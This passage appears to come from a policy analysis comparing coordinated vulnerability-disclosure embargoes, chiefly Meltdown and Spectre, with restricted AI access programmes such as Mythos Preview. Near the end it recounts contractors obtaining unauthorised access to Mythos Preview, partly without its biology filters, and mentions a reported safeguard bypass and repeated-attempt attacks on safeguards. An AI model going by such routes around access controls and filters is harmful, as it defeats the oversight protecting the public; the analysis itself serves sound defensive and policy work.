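| Publishing a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Giving full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Turning to a coordinator if the maintainer doesn't answer | 30 days | 15 days |

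A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. When the same mistake affects many projects, Anthropic aims to tell all of them before it publishes. CERT/CC has struggled with this horizontal problem since 2002.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day window assumed human-speed repairs and little chance that anyone else would find the same flaw. Some maintainers had already stopped assuming this. In the public email discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jeremy Stanley felt "sorely tempted" to stop embargoing flaws found with AI because others could easily find them too. Tarreau (2026) replied that this was increasingly Tarreau's own practice, which involved releasing fixes quickly and leaving unneeded details out of the public description. This protects users sooner, but it is close to the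 silent fixes that CISA advises against.

Backlogs of unreported flaws are an old problem, but this one is larger than before. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's list of possible flaws grew by about 15,000, while the number it had reported grew by about 3,500. In June, Garrity calculated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that reporting everything already on the list would take about 2.4 years at the pace up to then. Garrity also noticed that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without being published. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it still had serious findings past the deadline and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly.

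The free scans that Anthropic has offered open-source projects since October get findings to maintainers faster. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that the findings go straight to maintainers who sign up, with no human review. Those maintainers have to sort the real flaws from the false ones themselves. The new deadlines don't apply to these findings.

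These figures exclude the flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own systems, more than 10,000 of them high- or critical-severity, in about the first month. Partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). An Anthropic spokeswoman cited by Tech Brew said the partners themselves had asked for that confidentiality. Critics said it left smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, and The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had objected in private. In May, Anthropic began to let partners share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers or the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

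The Internet Governance Project also saw a problem with Anthropic doing several jobs at once. In the bug bounty market, a researcher finds the flaw, a separate platform checks it and the vendor fixes it. Anthropic finds flaws, coordinates their disclosure and decides who may use the tool. A neutral coordinator could take over some of this work. The July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that on 25 June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, launched Akrites, which gives important open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process.

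### Four hard cases

Suppose thieves copy a member's list of unpatched flaws. The list could be long, since Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious, in the programme's first weeks. Closing the member's account would not help, because the thieves would already have the information. The usual advice for an embargo leak like this is to speed up the patches and publish whatever guidance exists. But a company that can rush out one patch may not manage 400, and public warnings about all of them would help other attackers decide where to look.

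Anthropic reduces this risk in its public ledger by listing only a hash of each unpublished finding, which is a code computed from its details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. Members and maintainers still need readable copies. ComplexDiscovery warns that members may also face questions about how long to preserve these lists, because they could become relevant in disputes after a break-in.

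Stolen weights are as hard to recover as a leaked fact. The thief can run the model without filters or logs, and can train away its refusals. When a flaw leaks, publishing it gives users a warning and perhaps a workaround. But if one government steals a model's weights, releasing the model to everyone would be dangerous, because criminals who didn't have it would get it too. The developer would do better to announce the theft and give more defenders access. The case for restricting the model weakens only as copies spread, and restriction achieves little once anyone can download an equivalent.

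A member of the programme could also scan the product of a company outside it. Suppose Alder, the email company, has access and Birch, which makes hospital records software, does not. In its launch text, as Willison quotes it, Anthropic described partners securing "their foundational systems" and expected them to test finished programs without seeing the source code. Alder could use the same technique on its copy of Birch's software. If Alder reports a flaw it finds to Birch, the two companies have an ordinary embargo with Alder as the finder. If Alder keeps the flaw to itself, the hospitals that use Birch's software are exposed to whatever Alder does with the knowledge, and to anyone who steals it.

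An embargo list would normally include Birch, because its product has the flaw. An access programme gives Birch no such protection. Partners received permission to share in May, but that is weaker than a duty to report. In its own research, Anthropic examines closed-source software only with authorisation. Applying that rule to members would stop the secret searches, but it would also stop Alder from finding flaws that Birch would want to know about.

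The last case is a public model whose safeguards sometimes fail. Suppose they let through one harmful request in 200, and that each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 300 times has a 78% chance of at least one success, although real attacks usually need many answers, so one may not be enough. If the developer closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to under 10%, but the attacker may open another account. The harm from an imperfect safeguard therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices and reacts. Embargoes have no close equivalent to closing an account. After a partial leak, outsiders might know which component has a flaw and have to find the rest themselves, but nobody can cut them off for trying too often.

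### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from embargoes applies to an access programme only where the cause behind the lesson is also present. Testing this means finding out why something happened in an embargo, then checking whether the same cause exists in the part of the programme under discussion.

Longer embargo lists are more likely to leak because each recipient can pass the secret on and nobody can take it back. The same is true of unpatched vulnerabilities that members of an early-access programme find. A member's account can also be passed on, but the developer can close it. More members still means more passwords to steal, but a programme that detects intruders quickly can have a longer list than an embargo can.

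The advice is to end an embargo once the flaw is public, because users can then patch the flaw or work around it. No patch protects people from every attack a model could help with, so the theft of an account with access to the model is not a reason to give everyone access.

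## The Meltdown and Spectre embargo of 2017–2018

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in nearly every modern processor. Google and several other research teams made them public on 3 January 2018. By then the chip makers had known about them for seven months, a growing number of other companies had also learned of them, and the chip makers had planned to keep them secret for six more days. The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018) quotes Will Dormann, an analyst at CERT/CC, who called the embargo the largest multi-party case the centre had ever been part of. It is also unusually well documented, because Congress asked the companies to explain their actions and some of the programmers who wrote the fixes gave talks about it out of annoyance.

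### What the flaws allowed

A processor often has to wait for data from memory. To avoid sitting idle, it predicts what the program will do next and starts on that work, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. But the data it fetched from memory stays in the cache, a small store that the processor can read much faster than main memory.

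Horn, a researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, showed how an attacker can use those leftovers (Horn 2018). The attacker steers the processor into speculatively reading a secret the attacker isn't allowed to see, and then into fetching one of two harmless pieces of data, depending on whether a bit of the secret is 0 or 1. The processor discards the results, but the fetched piece stays in the cache. The attacker times how long each piece takes to read and works out the bit from which one is quicker. On one Intel chip, Horn's program read protected memory at about 2,000 bytes a second. At that speed, an attacker who has found where a 16-character password is stored can read it in less than a hundredth of a second.

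Meltdown let an ordinary program read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every user's data. Spectre's two variants tricked other software into exposing its own memory. Manion told the Senate that fully fixing most of these flaws would require newly designed processors.

In the meantime, many companies had to act together. Chip makers had to supply new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that they can change after selling it. Operating-system makers had to rewrite parts of their kernels. For Meltdown, they moved the kernel's memory out of reach of ordinary programs, which slowed computers down. Browser makers had to act because a web page can run code on a visitor's machine. Cloud companies had perhaps the most to lose, because they rent shares of one machine to unrelated customers. Horn had read a host machine's memory from inside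 a customer's share.

### Who learned when

Horn emailed Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (Gleixner, 2019) and some other accounts date the start of the embargo to July. June is more likely right, because both Horn, who sent the email, and Intel (2018), in its letter to Congress, give that month. The confusion may come from Meltdown, which the email did not cover. Horn's team had thought the attack unlikely to work, then tested it and reported it sometime before 28 July.

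Several of the dates below come from Gleixner, who helps maintain the kernel of Linux, the open-source operating system on most cloud servers. Others come from two conference panels. TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) reports on a panel of company security staff, and Edge's *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (2018) reports on a panel of open-source developers.

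| When | Who learned | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm | 7 months |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team | 5½ months |
| August | Microsoft, Apple and others | 4 to 5 months |
| September (Gleixner) or late November (Red Hat's own account) | Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux | 1 to 4 months |
| Late October | Some Linux kernel developers, who heard part of the story about Meltdown | 10 weeks |
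| 21 December | The Linux developers responsible for Intel and AMD processors, who now heard about Spectre | 13 days |
| Around 23 December | FreeBSD and the other BSD projects, a family of open-source operating systems | 11 days |
| 3 January 2018, or from rumours that week | CERT/CC, the US government's response team and most small cloud companies | None |

Some of these delays were accidents. Horn wrote to the chip makers that nobody had told the rest of Google yet, and asked them not to share details unnecessarily. They assumed that Google's security staff already knew, so Google lost 45 days, even though its own researcher had found the flaw. The work extended to web browsers only in late October, after Microsoft had built an attack that worked on them.

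Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have run out on 30 August. After talking to the companies, Project Zero extended it to 9 January, 222 days after Horn's email.

Intel also kept the companies on the list apart. According to Gleixner, it had a separate team for each Linux vendor, and the vendors couldn't talk to each other. *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown, Spectre Response* (Kerner, 2018) reports similar complaints from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel. He said that SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical normally work on such problems together, but this time each developed its own solution. Intel never told Oracle about the flaws, and it shut out Debian, a free version of Linux, although Kroah-Hartman said that most of the world runs either Debian or a kernel of its own. Intel didn't let kernel developers talk to one another until the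 last week of December, after they had "yelled" and "pleaded".

The larger companies left this arrangement earlier. In early November the chip makers, the researchers and a few vendors met in person. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the meeting a turning point and was amazed that a Google engineer explained one of Google's defences to competitors. That defence, Retpoline, became one of the best available against Spectre.

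Doerr estimated that thousands of people across the industry eventually worked on the flaws. Yet the people who had to fix Spectre in Linux got 13 days, over Christmas. The embargo therefore carried the leak risk of informing so many people without the main benefit, which is including those who can write the fixes.

### How the secret came out

Outsiders worked out the secret, mostly by watching Linux, whose developers discuss and publish their changes in the open. Nobody seems to have leaked it to a journalist.

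The developers fixing Meltdown had a cover story for their patches. In June 2017, researchers at Graz University of Technology had published a way to separate the kernel's memory from other programs. Their stated purpose was to stop attackers from learning where in memory the kernel sat, a much smaller problem than Meltdown. In October, developers posted patches based on that work, and in November they cleaned them up and renamed them. The same month, a researcher noticed a similar change in a test version of Windows.

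The story became harder to believe in December. On the 18th, one day after a new kernel release, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, accepted a related patch that would normally have waited for the next release. The work also slowed the system down, and Torvalds was famous for blocking patches that did that. Kees Cook, a Google kernel developer who knew the secret, later summed up the outsiders' reaction as "Wow, Linus is happy with this, something is terribly wrong". Two days after the merge, the Linux journalist Jonathan Corbet wrote that the work looked like a security patch with a deadline.

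AMD had an understandable commercial reason to object to the patch, which treated all processors of the type that Intel and AMD make as faulty and so would have slowed AMD's chips too. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote to the public mailing list to explain why its chips didn't need the patch. The email mentioned "speculative references", which gave readers a clue to the flaw. Chris Williams of The Register, a technology news site, told The Verge that this email was the trigger, because nobody had publicly connected the patches with speculation before.

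On 1 January, python sweetness' blog post *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018) pointed out that developers had merged the series in under three months, though changes to this part of the kernel usually go through many seasons of review, rejection and argument. The next day, in *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018), The Register put together the rushed patches, the comments developers had redacted from the code, AMD's email and the published research, and guessed the nature of Meltdown almost exactly.

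On the morning of 3 January, a researcher known as brainsmoke, who was not under the embargo, posted evidence of a working attack. Google lifted the embargo that afternoon.

Williams defended The Register's decision not to wait, arguing that anyone clever enough to exploit the flaw could have worked it out without the article, and that users needed to know the coming patches were important. The Verge reports that brainsmoke used the rumours as a guide, which fits CERT/CC's warning about hints. But brainsmoke had presented related research on 28 December and might have succeeded without them. Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large, and dated the first public signs of it to November.

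Members of an AI access programme face the same risk whenever they hurry to fix open-source code. The restricted model doesn't leak this way, because outsiders can't use it just by working out that Microsoft has it.

### Faulty fixes and late ones

Many of the first updates caused new problems. Intel released microcode in January, then withdrew it because it made machines unstable. Microsoft's first Meltdown update for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer. That was worse than Meltdown, which only let attackers read memory. Another Windows update left some computers with AMD processors unable to start, and certain Lenovo machines running SUSE Linux could stop working. Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) mentions that updates crashed the computers of some State Department staff.

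The Spectre fixes for Linux were in the worst state. Developers couldn't put them through their normal open review, because they had no innocent explanation for the patches and any public mention of speculative execution would have given the secret away. When the embargo ended there were three competing sets of patches, and Gleixner describes all three as broken. Corbet said that some did not fix what they were supposed to fix. Paul Kocher, one of the researchers who reported the flaws, told Communications of the ACM that a program with a faulty Spectre fix still works normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the error. Gleixner remembered the ten days after publication as more horrible than all the work on Meltdown.

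Even correct fixes slowed computers down. The Register reported that one test of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, ran 17 to 23% slower with the Meltdown patch. Manion said that busy servers slowed down the most, and that people who use a computer alone might gain little security from the updates.

Losing the last six days probably caused little of this. AppleInsider's *Congress questions Apple, others over decision to keep Meltdown and Spectre details* quotes a letter from House committee leaders, who thought the change of date had not seriously harmed the response. By 9 January Microsoft had patches for 41 of the 45 versions of Windows it supported. Manion attributed the faulty updates to the difficulty of the problem and, in some cases, to a lack of time beforehand.

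Late notice did more damage than the embargo's early end, and FreeBSD is the clearest example. On 8 January, one day before the planned publication, the project's security officer wrote in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre* (Tetlow, 2018) that developers hoped to finish writing their Meltdown fix that week and would probably still be testing it the next. Tetlow blamed the delay on the late notice. FreeBSD's users would have had no patch on 9 January even if the embargo had held.

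Small cloud companies were in a similar position. DigitalOcean learned of a possible flaw in the week of publication, whereas its larger rival Amazon had warned customers in mid-December to expect restarts on 5 January. DigitalOcean complained that Intel's "strict embargo" kept it from understanding the problem. It began restarting customers' machines on 5 February and finished on 17 April, 104 days after publication. The embargo explains only part of that wait. DigitalOcean believed its systems were already safe from Meltdown, and it chose to test the Spectre fixes thoroughly instead of installing a series of temporary ones. It also avoided Intel's faulty microcode.

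The small companies got little help from the chip makers, so they helped each other. The French firm Scaleway contacted two competitors, Packet and OVH, and they set up a shared chat channel, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. More than 25 providers were soon sharing information, and Amazon, which had known about the flaws for months, later joined them. Divio, a small firm that hosts websites, put its customers' sites into read-only mode while it waited for fixes.

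CERT/CC's exclusion affected the public more directly, because many organisations rely on its warnings. Its first warning, published on 3 January, listed replacing the processor as the only solution. This was technically correct, but it alarmed people who managed thousands of machines, and a few days later CERT/CC changed the advice to installing patches. Dormann said CERT/CC would have written a more accurate document if it had been told earlier.

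### Was the embargo a success?

Manion called the process "reasonably successful" because competitors had cooperated and the big software and cloud companies had protected many users at once. But Manion thought it put too much weight on preventing an early leak. CERT/CC would have told more vendors and accepted a higher risk of one. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told. That is a good record, though few of those cases would have interested the press or a spy agency as much as this one.

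Cook thought the companies had done badly at choosing whom to tell, but that the embargo itself had been fairly successful, since it lasted six months and broke only six days early. If the news had come out in July, users would have waited months for any fix. Others had called the whole affair a "complete disaster", but Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards on disclosure, told The Verge it was probably the best anyone could have done.

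Jessie Frazelle, who worked at Microsoft on software for running cloud services, called the embargo an "absolute shitshow". Small cloud companies bought plenty of Intel's hardware but heard nothing in advance, while an "exclusive club" with unclear rules of entry got months to prepare. Kroah-Hartman said that "Intel really messed up on this". These judgements sound much harsher than Cook's, but they fit the same facts. Frazelle and Kroah-Hartman mainly objected to who was told, when, and whether those people could talk to each other. Frazelle was also surprised that the secret had held so long.

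Intel told Congress in its letter that it had informed only companies that could help protect users, and that telling more of the industry would have raised the risk of a leak without producing fixes any faster. It also gave governments no warning, though it had planned to brief them shortly before 9 January. Its claim about speed is doubtful, because FreeBSD needed more time and Cook recalled that work on the Linux fix seemed to accelerate once the kernel's maintainers knew. Intel had a better case for leaving out the operators of power stations and factories, who don't write kernel patches. They do have to test them, however, and the chairmen of the two congressional committees, Thune and Walden, wrote that late notice to companies that test patches extensively can significantly increase the risks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up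 on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018).

Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, went further. He argued that governments with strong spy agencies probably learned of Meltdown and Spectre at the same time as the embargo's members, because they monitor the channels that companies use to discuss such flaws. In that case, he said, it would have been better to publish and let the whole community work on the fixes.

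Huang offered no evidence that any government knew. Intel told Congress there was no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws, although an attack that only reads memory is hard to notice. Even if Huang was right about the spies, publication would have informed everyone else, so openness had to shorten the work on fixes enough to make up for the extra attackers. If, for example, the fixes took seven months in secret and three in the open, users would face seven months of attacks by spies under secrecy, or three months of attacks by spies and criminals under openness. Openness would then do less harm only if spies did more than three-quarters as much damage per month as criminals.

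A government official might accept those terms, but a household with a bank account to protect probably shouldn't. Companies could have gained much of the speed by telling the Linux and BSD developers privately in the summer, without telling criminals.

### The Linux process for hardware flaws

Intel handled later flaws of the same family differently. When researchers published one called Foreshadow in August 2018, Kroah-Hartman said Linux developers had properly heard about it in advance and had worked on the fixes together. Windows and Linux developers had also begun to fix bugs for each other through what he called a "wonderful back channel". Gleixner described the handling of three later groups of flaws, including Foreshadow's, as "almost business as usual".

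Whenever the developers needed another expert, the hardware company's lawyers wanted a non-disclosure agreement. The Linux kernel community cannot sign one because it is not a legal body, so adding each expert became a struggle.

In 2019 the community wrote down a process to replace these agreements. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*, it works like this:

1. The finder or hardware company writes to an encrypted address that reaches three named security officers. In the 2019 version they are Torvalds, Kroah-Hartman and Gleixner.
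2. The officers choose a few developers who know the affected part of the kernel. Each must agree to a memorandum of understanding, a public statement of how the community keeps such secrets.
3. Those developers discuss and review patches on an encrypted mailing list for that flaw, much as they would in public, and store the code privately.
4. They bring in further experts when they need them, and tell the company that they have done so.
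5. Everyone involved negotiates the publication date. The wait should be as short as the fixes allow, and nobody should lengthen it to suit a conference talk.

A developer who breaks the pledge loses access to the current discussion and all future ones. The documentation calls this a highly effective deterrent. This is plausible because a kernel specialist's reputation depends on colleagues' trust, but the threat works only on people who want to stay in the community. Exclusion is a stronger threat in an AI access programme because members who are excluded also lose access to the model.

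The fourth step is the largest change from 2017, when Intel decided which Linux developers could know about the flaws and whether they could talk to each other. Under the new process, the people writing the fix decide whom they need. The hardware company still decides when to contact them, so the process can't prevent another five-month delay before they are told.

Gleixner found that three emails in ten broke the existing software for encrypted mailing lists, so he wrote a replacement, which handled more than 3,500 messages in 18 months. The community also asked companies to appoint "ambassadors", employees who could explain the process to their colleagues. Gleixner reported in 2019 that all the major companies had agreed to the process, but the early list of ambassadors included no one from Intel, AMD or Arm, the three companies that had received Horn's email.

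The best evidence that cooperation improved comes from 2018 and early 2019, before the community had written the process down. Intel's change of attitude was probably a large part of the reason. The record since then is harder to judge. Slashdot's *Spectre Flaws Still Haunt Intel, AMD as Researchers Found Fresh Attack Method* describes a later flaw that vendors heard about in June 2024 and the public in October. That four-month embargo was shorter than the seven months for Meltdown and Spectre, but the flaw also affected fewer products. New cases are still appearing. In August 2026 The Hacker News reported that MIT researchers had bypassed Linux's default defences against one of the two original Spectre variants.

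## How embargoes and restricted models leak

Meltdown leaked because outsiders watched programmers repairing it. Other embargoes have leaked because a member published on the wrong day, a partner apparently passed information on, or the announcement of a fix hinted too clearly at the flaw. A rule that prevents one kind of leak may do nothing about another. For example, the threat of expulsion won't stop a member from accidentally publishing a web page a week early.

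CERT/CC says malicious leaks are rare. Most of its examples involve carelessness, such as an email copied to someone who didn't need it, or a person who talks too much at a conference.

### Early publication by mistake

In 2023 researchers at the security company Binarly found flaws in the code that reads the manufacturer's logo a personal computer usually shows when it starts. They named the flaws LogoFAIL. An attacker who replaced the logo with a specially made image could take over the machine before the operating system and most security software had started. A few specialist firms write the start-up code for most PC makers, so the fixes had to pass down a long supply chain. The parties agreed to publish the flaws on 6 December.

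Phoenix Technologies, one of those specialist firms, published its advisory on 28 November, eight days early, and later removed it, according to jericho.blog. Removing a page doesn't affect copies that people have already saved.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a mistake like this has happened, so any count of broken embargoes includes some guesswork. In another case that jericho.blog describes, Dell released a fix for start-up code and linked to a bulletin from the chip maker AMD, but the bulletin didn't mention the flaw that Dell had listed. Dell may have published ahead of AMD, cited the wrong catalogue number, or fixed a flaw that only its own machines had.

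### Inference from a public fix

In spring 2026 Hyunwoo Kim found a flaw in the Linux kernel, called it Dirty Frag and reported it to the kernel's security team. The embargo was due to end on 12 May, but a fix appeared in the kernel's public code before then. Brad Spengler, a security researcher, posted a link to the change without comment. He does this often, and regular readers take it as a sign that a change repairs a security flaw, whatever its description says. A researcher known as _SiCk followed the link, worked out the flaw, wrote a working exploit and published it on 7 May.

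The embargo ended five days early, but _SiCk had broken no promise because they had never received any private information. Kim told a public security mailing list that the embargo "has now been broken" and posted the technical details with another working exploit. For a short time, readers thought there were two flaws because _SiCk had named this one Copy Fail 2.

Someone on the list asked how the embargo had broken. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who had complained about Intel's secrecy over Meltdown, replied twice with catalogue numbers for the flaws but didn't answer the question. The embargo may have broken simply because Linux developers work in public, so their fix has to appear before all the companies that ship Linux can deliver it. According to jericho.blog, so many companies ship Linux that fully coordinated disclosure of any kernel flaw is impossible.

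### A partner suspected of passing information on

Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has told selected security companies about flaws shortly before Microsoft publishes the patches. They use this information to make antivirus programs and firewalls recognise attacks, which protects customers who haven't installed the patch yet. MAPP's members resemble those of an AI access programme more than most embargo members do, because Microsoft picks them for their ability to defend others and most have no faulty product of their own to fix.

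On 13 March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Within days, code that used the flaw to crash computers appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised data in the code from the original report. The code also contained a label that looked like one of Microsoft's internal case numbers. In May, Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network-security company, from MAPP, saying it had broken its non-disclosure agreement.

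Microsoft established that a member had broken the rules. It did not publicly explain how the code had reached the website, or whether anyone at the member company had leaked it deliberately. The patch was already out, so the leak harmed only people who hadn't installed it.

A suspected leak in 2025 was more serious, though the evidence for it was thinner. In May of that year a contestant at a public hacking competition broke into SharePoint, a Microsoft product that organisations use to share documents, and privately gave Microsoft the details. Attackers began exploiting the flaws on 7 July, the day before Microsoft released patches. Microsoft attributed the attacks to groups based in China. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the competition, noted that MAPP had informed its members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and believed that somebody had leaked the information. Bloomberg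 News reported later that month that Microsoft was investigating whether the information had come from MAPP.

The dates fit a leak, but a capable group could also have started looking for the flaws in May, when the competition showed publicly that SharePoint could be broken into. In August, without naming a culprit, Microsoft stopped giving some Chinese members sample attack code in advance and instead offered them a written description when the patch came out. It may have suspected a leak it couldn't prove, or it may only have wanted to reduce the risk.

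### A guess from a partial announcement

To reach a website, a computer requests the site's numerical address from a server in the domain name system, or DNS. The server often has to get the answer from other servers, and then it stores it. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a practical way to plant a false answer in a server's memory. An attacker could use it to send everyone who relied on that server to a fake copy of their bank's website.

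Kaminsky met the main makers of DNS software at Microsoft's offices at the end of March. The embargo held for more than three months while they wrote patches, which they released together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until a conference talk on 6 August, to give people who run DNS servers time to install the patches, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public.

But the patches showed roughly where to look. An unpatched server accepted an answer only if it carried the right number out of about 65,000. Patched servers also varied a second number, so a forger might have to guess among billions of combinations. Experts could see from this that the attack involved forging answers, but they didn't know how the attacker got enough tries to guess correctly.

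On 21 July Thomas Dullien (better known as Halvar Flake), a researcher who didn't specialise in DNS, published a nearly correct guess. The security company Matasano already knew the details and had prepared a blog post for later. It published the post that day, confirming the guess, and quickly took it down, but copies spread and working exploits appeared within days. Server operators got 13 days before the leak instead of the planned 29.

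Matasano's post probably caused much of the harm, because a confirmed guess is more useful to an attacker than an unconfirmed one. Still, Dullien had needed only public information to make his guess. Kaminsky could have reduced the risk by announcing less, but server operators would then have had less reason to patch quickly. CERT/CC's general advice is to consider publishing sooner if even some of the information leaks.

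### How the risk grows with the group

Adding members gives an embargo more ways to fail. Suppose each member leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others. The secret survives only if all *n* members keep it, which has probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table shows the result for two values of *p*.

| Members | Secret holds if each leaks with probability 1% | Secret holds if each leaks with probability 0.01% |
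|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 99.98% |
| 20 | 82% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 61% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 13% | 98% |

If each company has a 1% chance of leaking, an embargo among two companies is safe, but one among 200 is very likely to leak. If the chance is 0.01%, the size of the group hardly matters. The risk of adding more companies therefore depends on which figure is closer to the truth.

CERT/CC's record suggests the lower rate. Manion knew of only "a few" leaks in tens of thousands of cases, and none by the US government's response teams. If there were 20,000 cases with two recipients each, a leak rate of 1% would have produced about 400 leaks. If "a few" means four, the rate was 0.01%. MAPP's record suggests a similar rate. From 2008 to the middle of 2025, Microsoft sent its members about 200 monthly rounds of information. If MAPP averaged 50 members, they had about 10,000 chances to leak, and Microsoft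 publicly confirmed one breach.

Both records count only leaks that somebody noticed and traced. If a spy reads an embargoed report and tells nobody, the embargo appears intact. The SharePoint attacks may also have involved a leak from MAPP, even if nobody ever proves it.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Members often share a mailing list or code store, so one break-in can expose all of them. If such a break-in is the only real danger and has a 1% chance, secrecy holds 99% of the time whether the list has two members or 200. This shared risk makes a large group safer than the formula implies, at least compared with 200 organisations that each carry their own 1% risk.

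Some members are also more likely to leak than others. Suppose that 190 of 200 members each leak with probability 0.1%, and the other ten each leak with probability 18.1%. The average is still 1%, and nothing leaks about 11% of the time. Removing the ten risky members raises that to 83%, although it shrinks the group by only 5%. A coordinator who can recognise the risky members therefore gains far more by leaving them out than by simply shortening the list. Recognising them in advance is difficult, and wrongly excluding an honest company leaves its customers unprotected.

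The risk of a leak also depends on whether a member is a person or a company. jericho.blog estimates that at least a couple of dozen people inside a single company can see a report, including managers, lawyers and the security team. If each of 24 people leaks with probability 0.1%, the company leaks with probability 2.4%. Twenty such companies would all keep a secret 62% of the time.

The formula covers only leaks by careless or disloyal members. Dullien's guess depended on the announcement, and would have been just as easy if half as many companies had known the details. One public code repository was enough for Dirty Frag to leak.

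### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group got in through a contractor's environment.

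Bloomberg's account came from one anonymous person and some documents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. These are good evidence that the group had access, but the evidence about what it did with that access is weaker. The source told Bloomberg that members had avoided cybersecurity work, reportedly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them, and claimed that they could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

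Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. The group reportedly still had access when the story came out.

In an interview for *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, reasoned that thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable, and that each addition to the group made it more likely. He may well be right about group size in general, but the outsiders got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, not a company on the list, so counting Glasswing's partners would not have revealed this risk.

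Anthropic's August 2026 risk report indicates roughly how large the uncounted group was. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people employed through outside vendors gave feedback on Anthropic's models, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. Most had no access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have gotten a job at one of the vendors before April 2026.

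The same risk report describes what appears to be the April incident. After an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at firms that label data for it had obtained a key they shouldn't have had and used models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route that day. Nobody took the model's weights or customers' data. The month, the contractors and the two weeks all match Bloomberg's story, so this is very probably the same incident, though The Next Web doesn't connect them.

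Lindner also assumed that if a random online forum had gained access, China must have too. Lindner inferred this from how easy the break-in looked, without direct evidence. According to techyes (2026), the news site Semafor reported in June that the White House feared a group linked to China had used Mythos. The White House didn't confirm this. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, instead mentioned a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards, but Anthropic denied that this bypass existed.

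### Why detection time matters

Anthropic could cut off the forum group's access, whereas nobody can take back the details of a leaked flaw. In June it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every user after a US government order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). It could also withdraw access selectively. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco kept the older preview model while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it.

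The harm from stolen access therefore depends on how long the thief has it. Imagine a programme with 200 members, each with a 1% chance per year that an outsider takes over its access, and suppose the developer needs 14 days to notice. The expected amount of illicit use is

200 × 0.01 × 14 = 28 days a year.

By the embargo formula, this programme has a 13% chance of getting through a year without an intrusion, so a secret shared on those terms would be effectively public. For the AI model, the same risk means about two intrusions a year of two weeks each, or 28 days of intrusion in total. If the developer could detect each intrusion in one day, the expected total would fall to two days, and the programme could grow to 2,800 members before the total returned to 28.

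Anthropic contained the April incident 90 minutes after somebody told the company about it, but by then the outsiders had already used Mythos Preview for about 14 days. Earlier detection would therefore have shortened their access far more than even an instant response to the tip.

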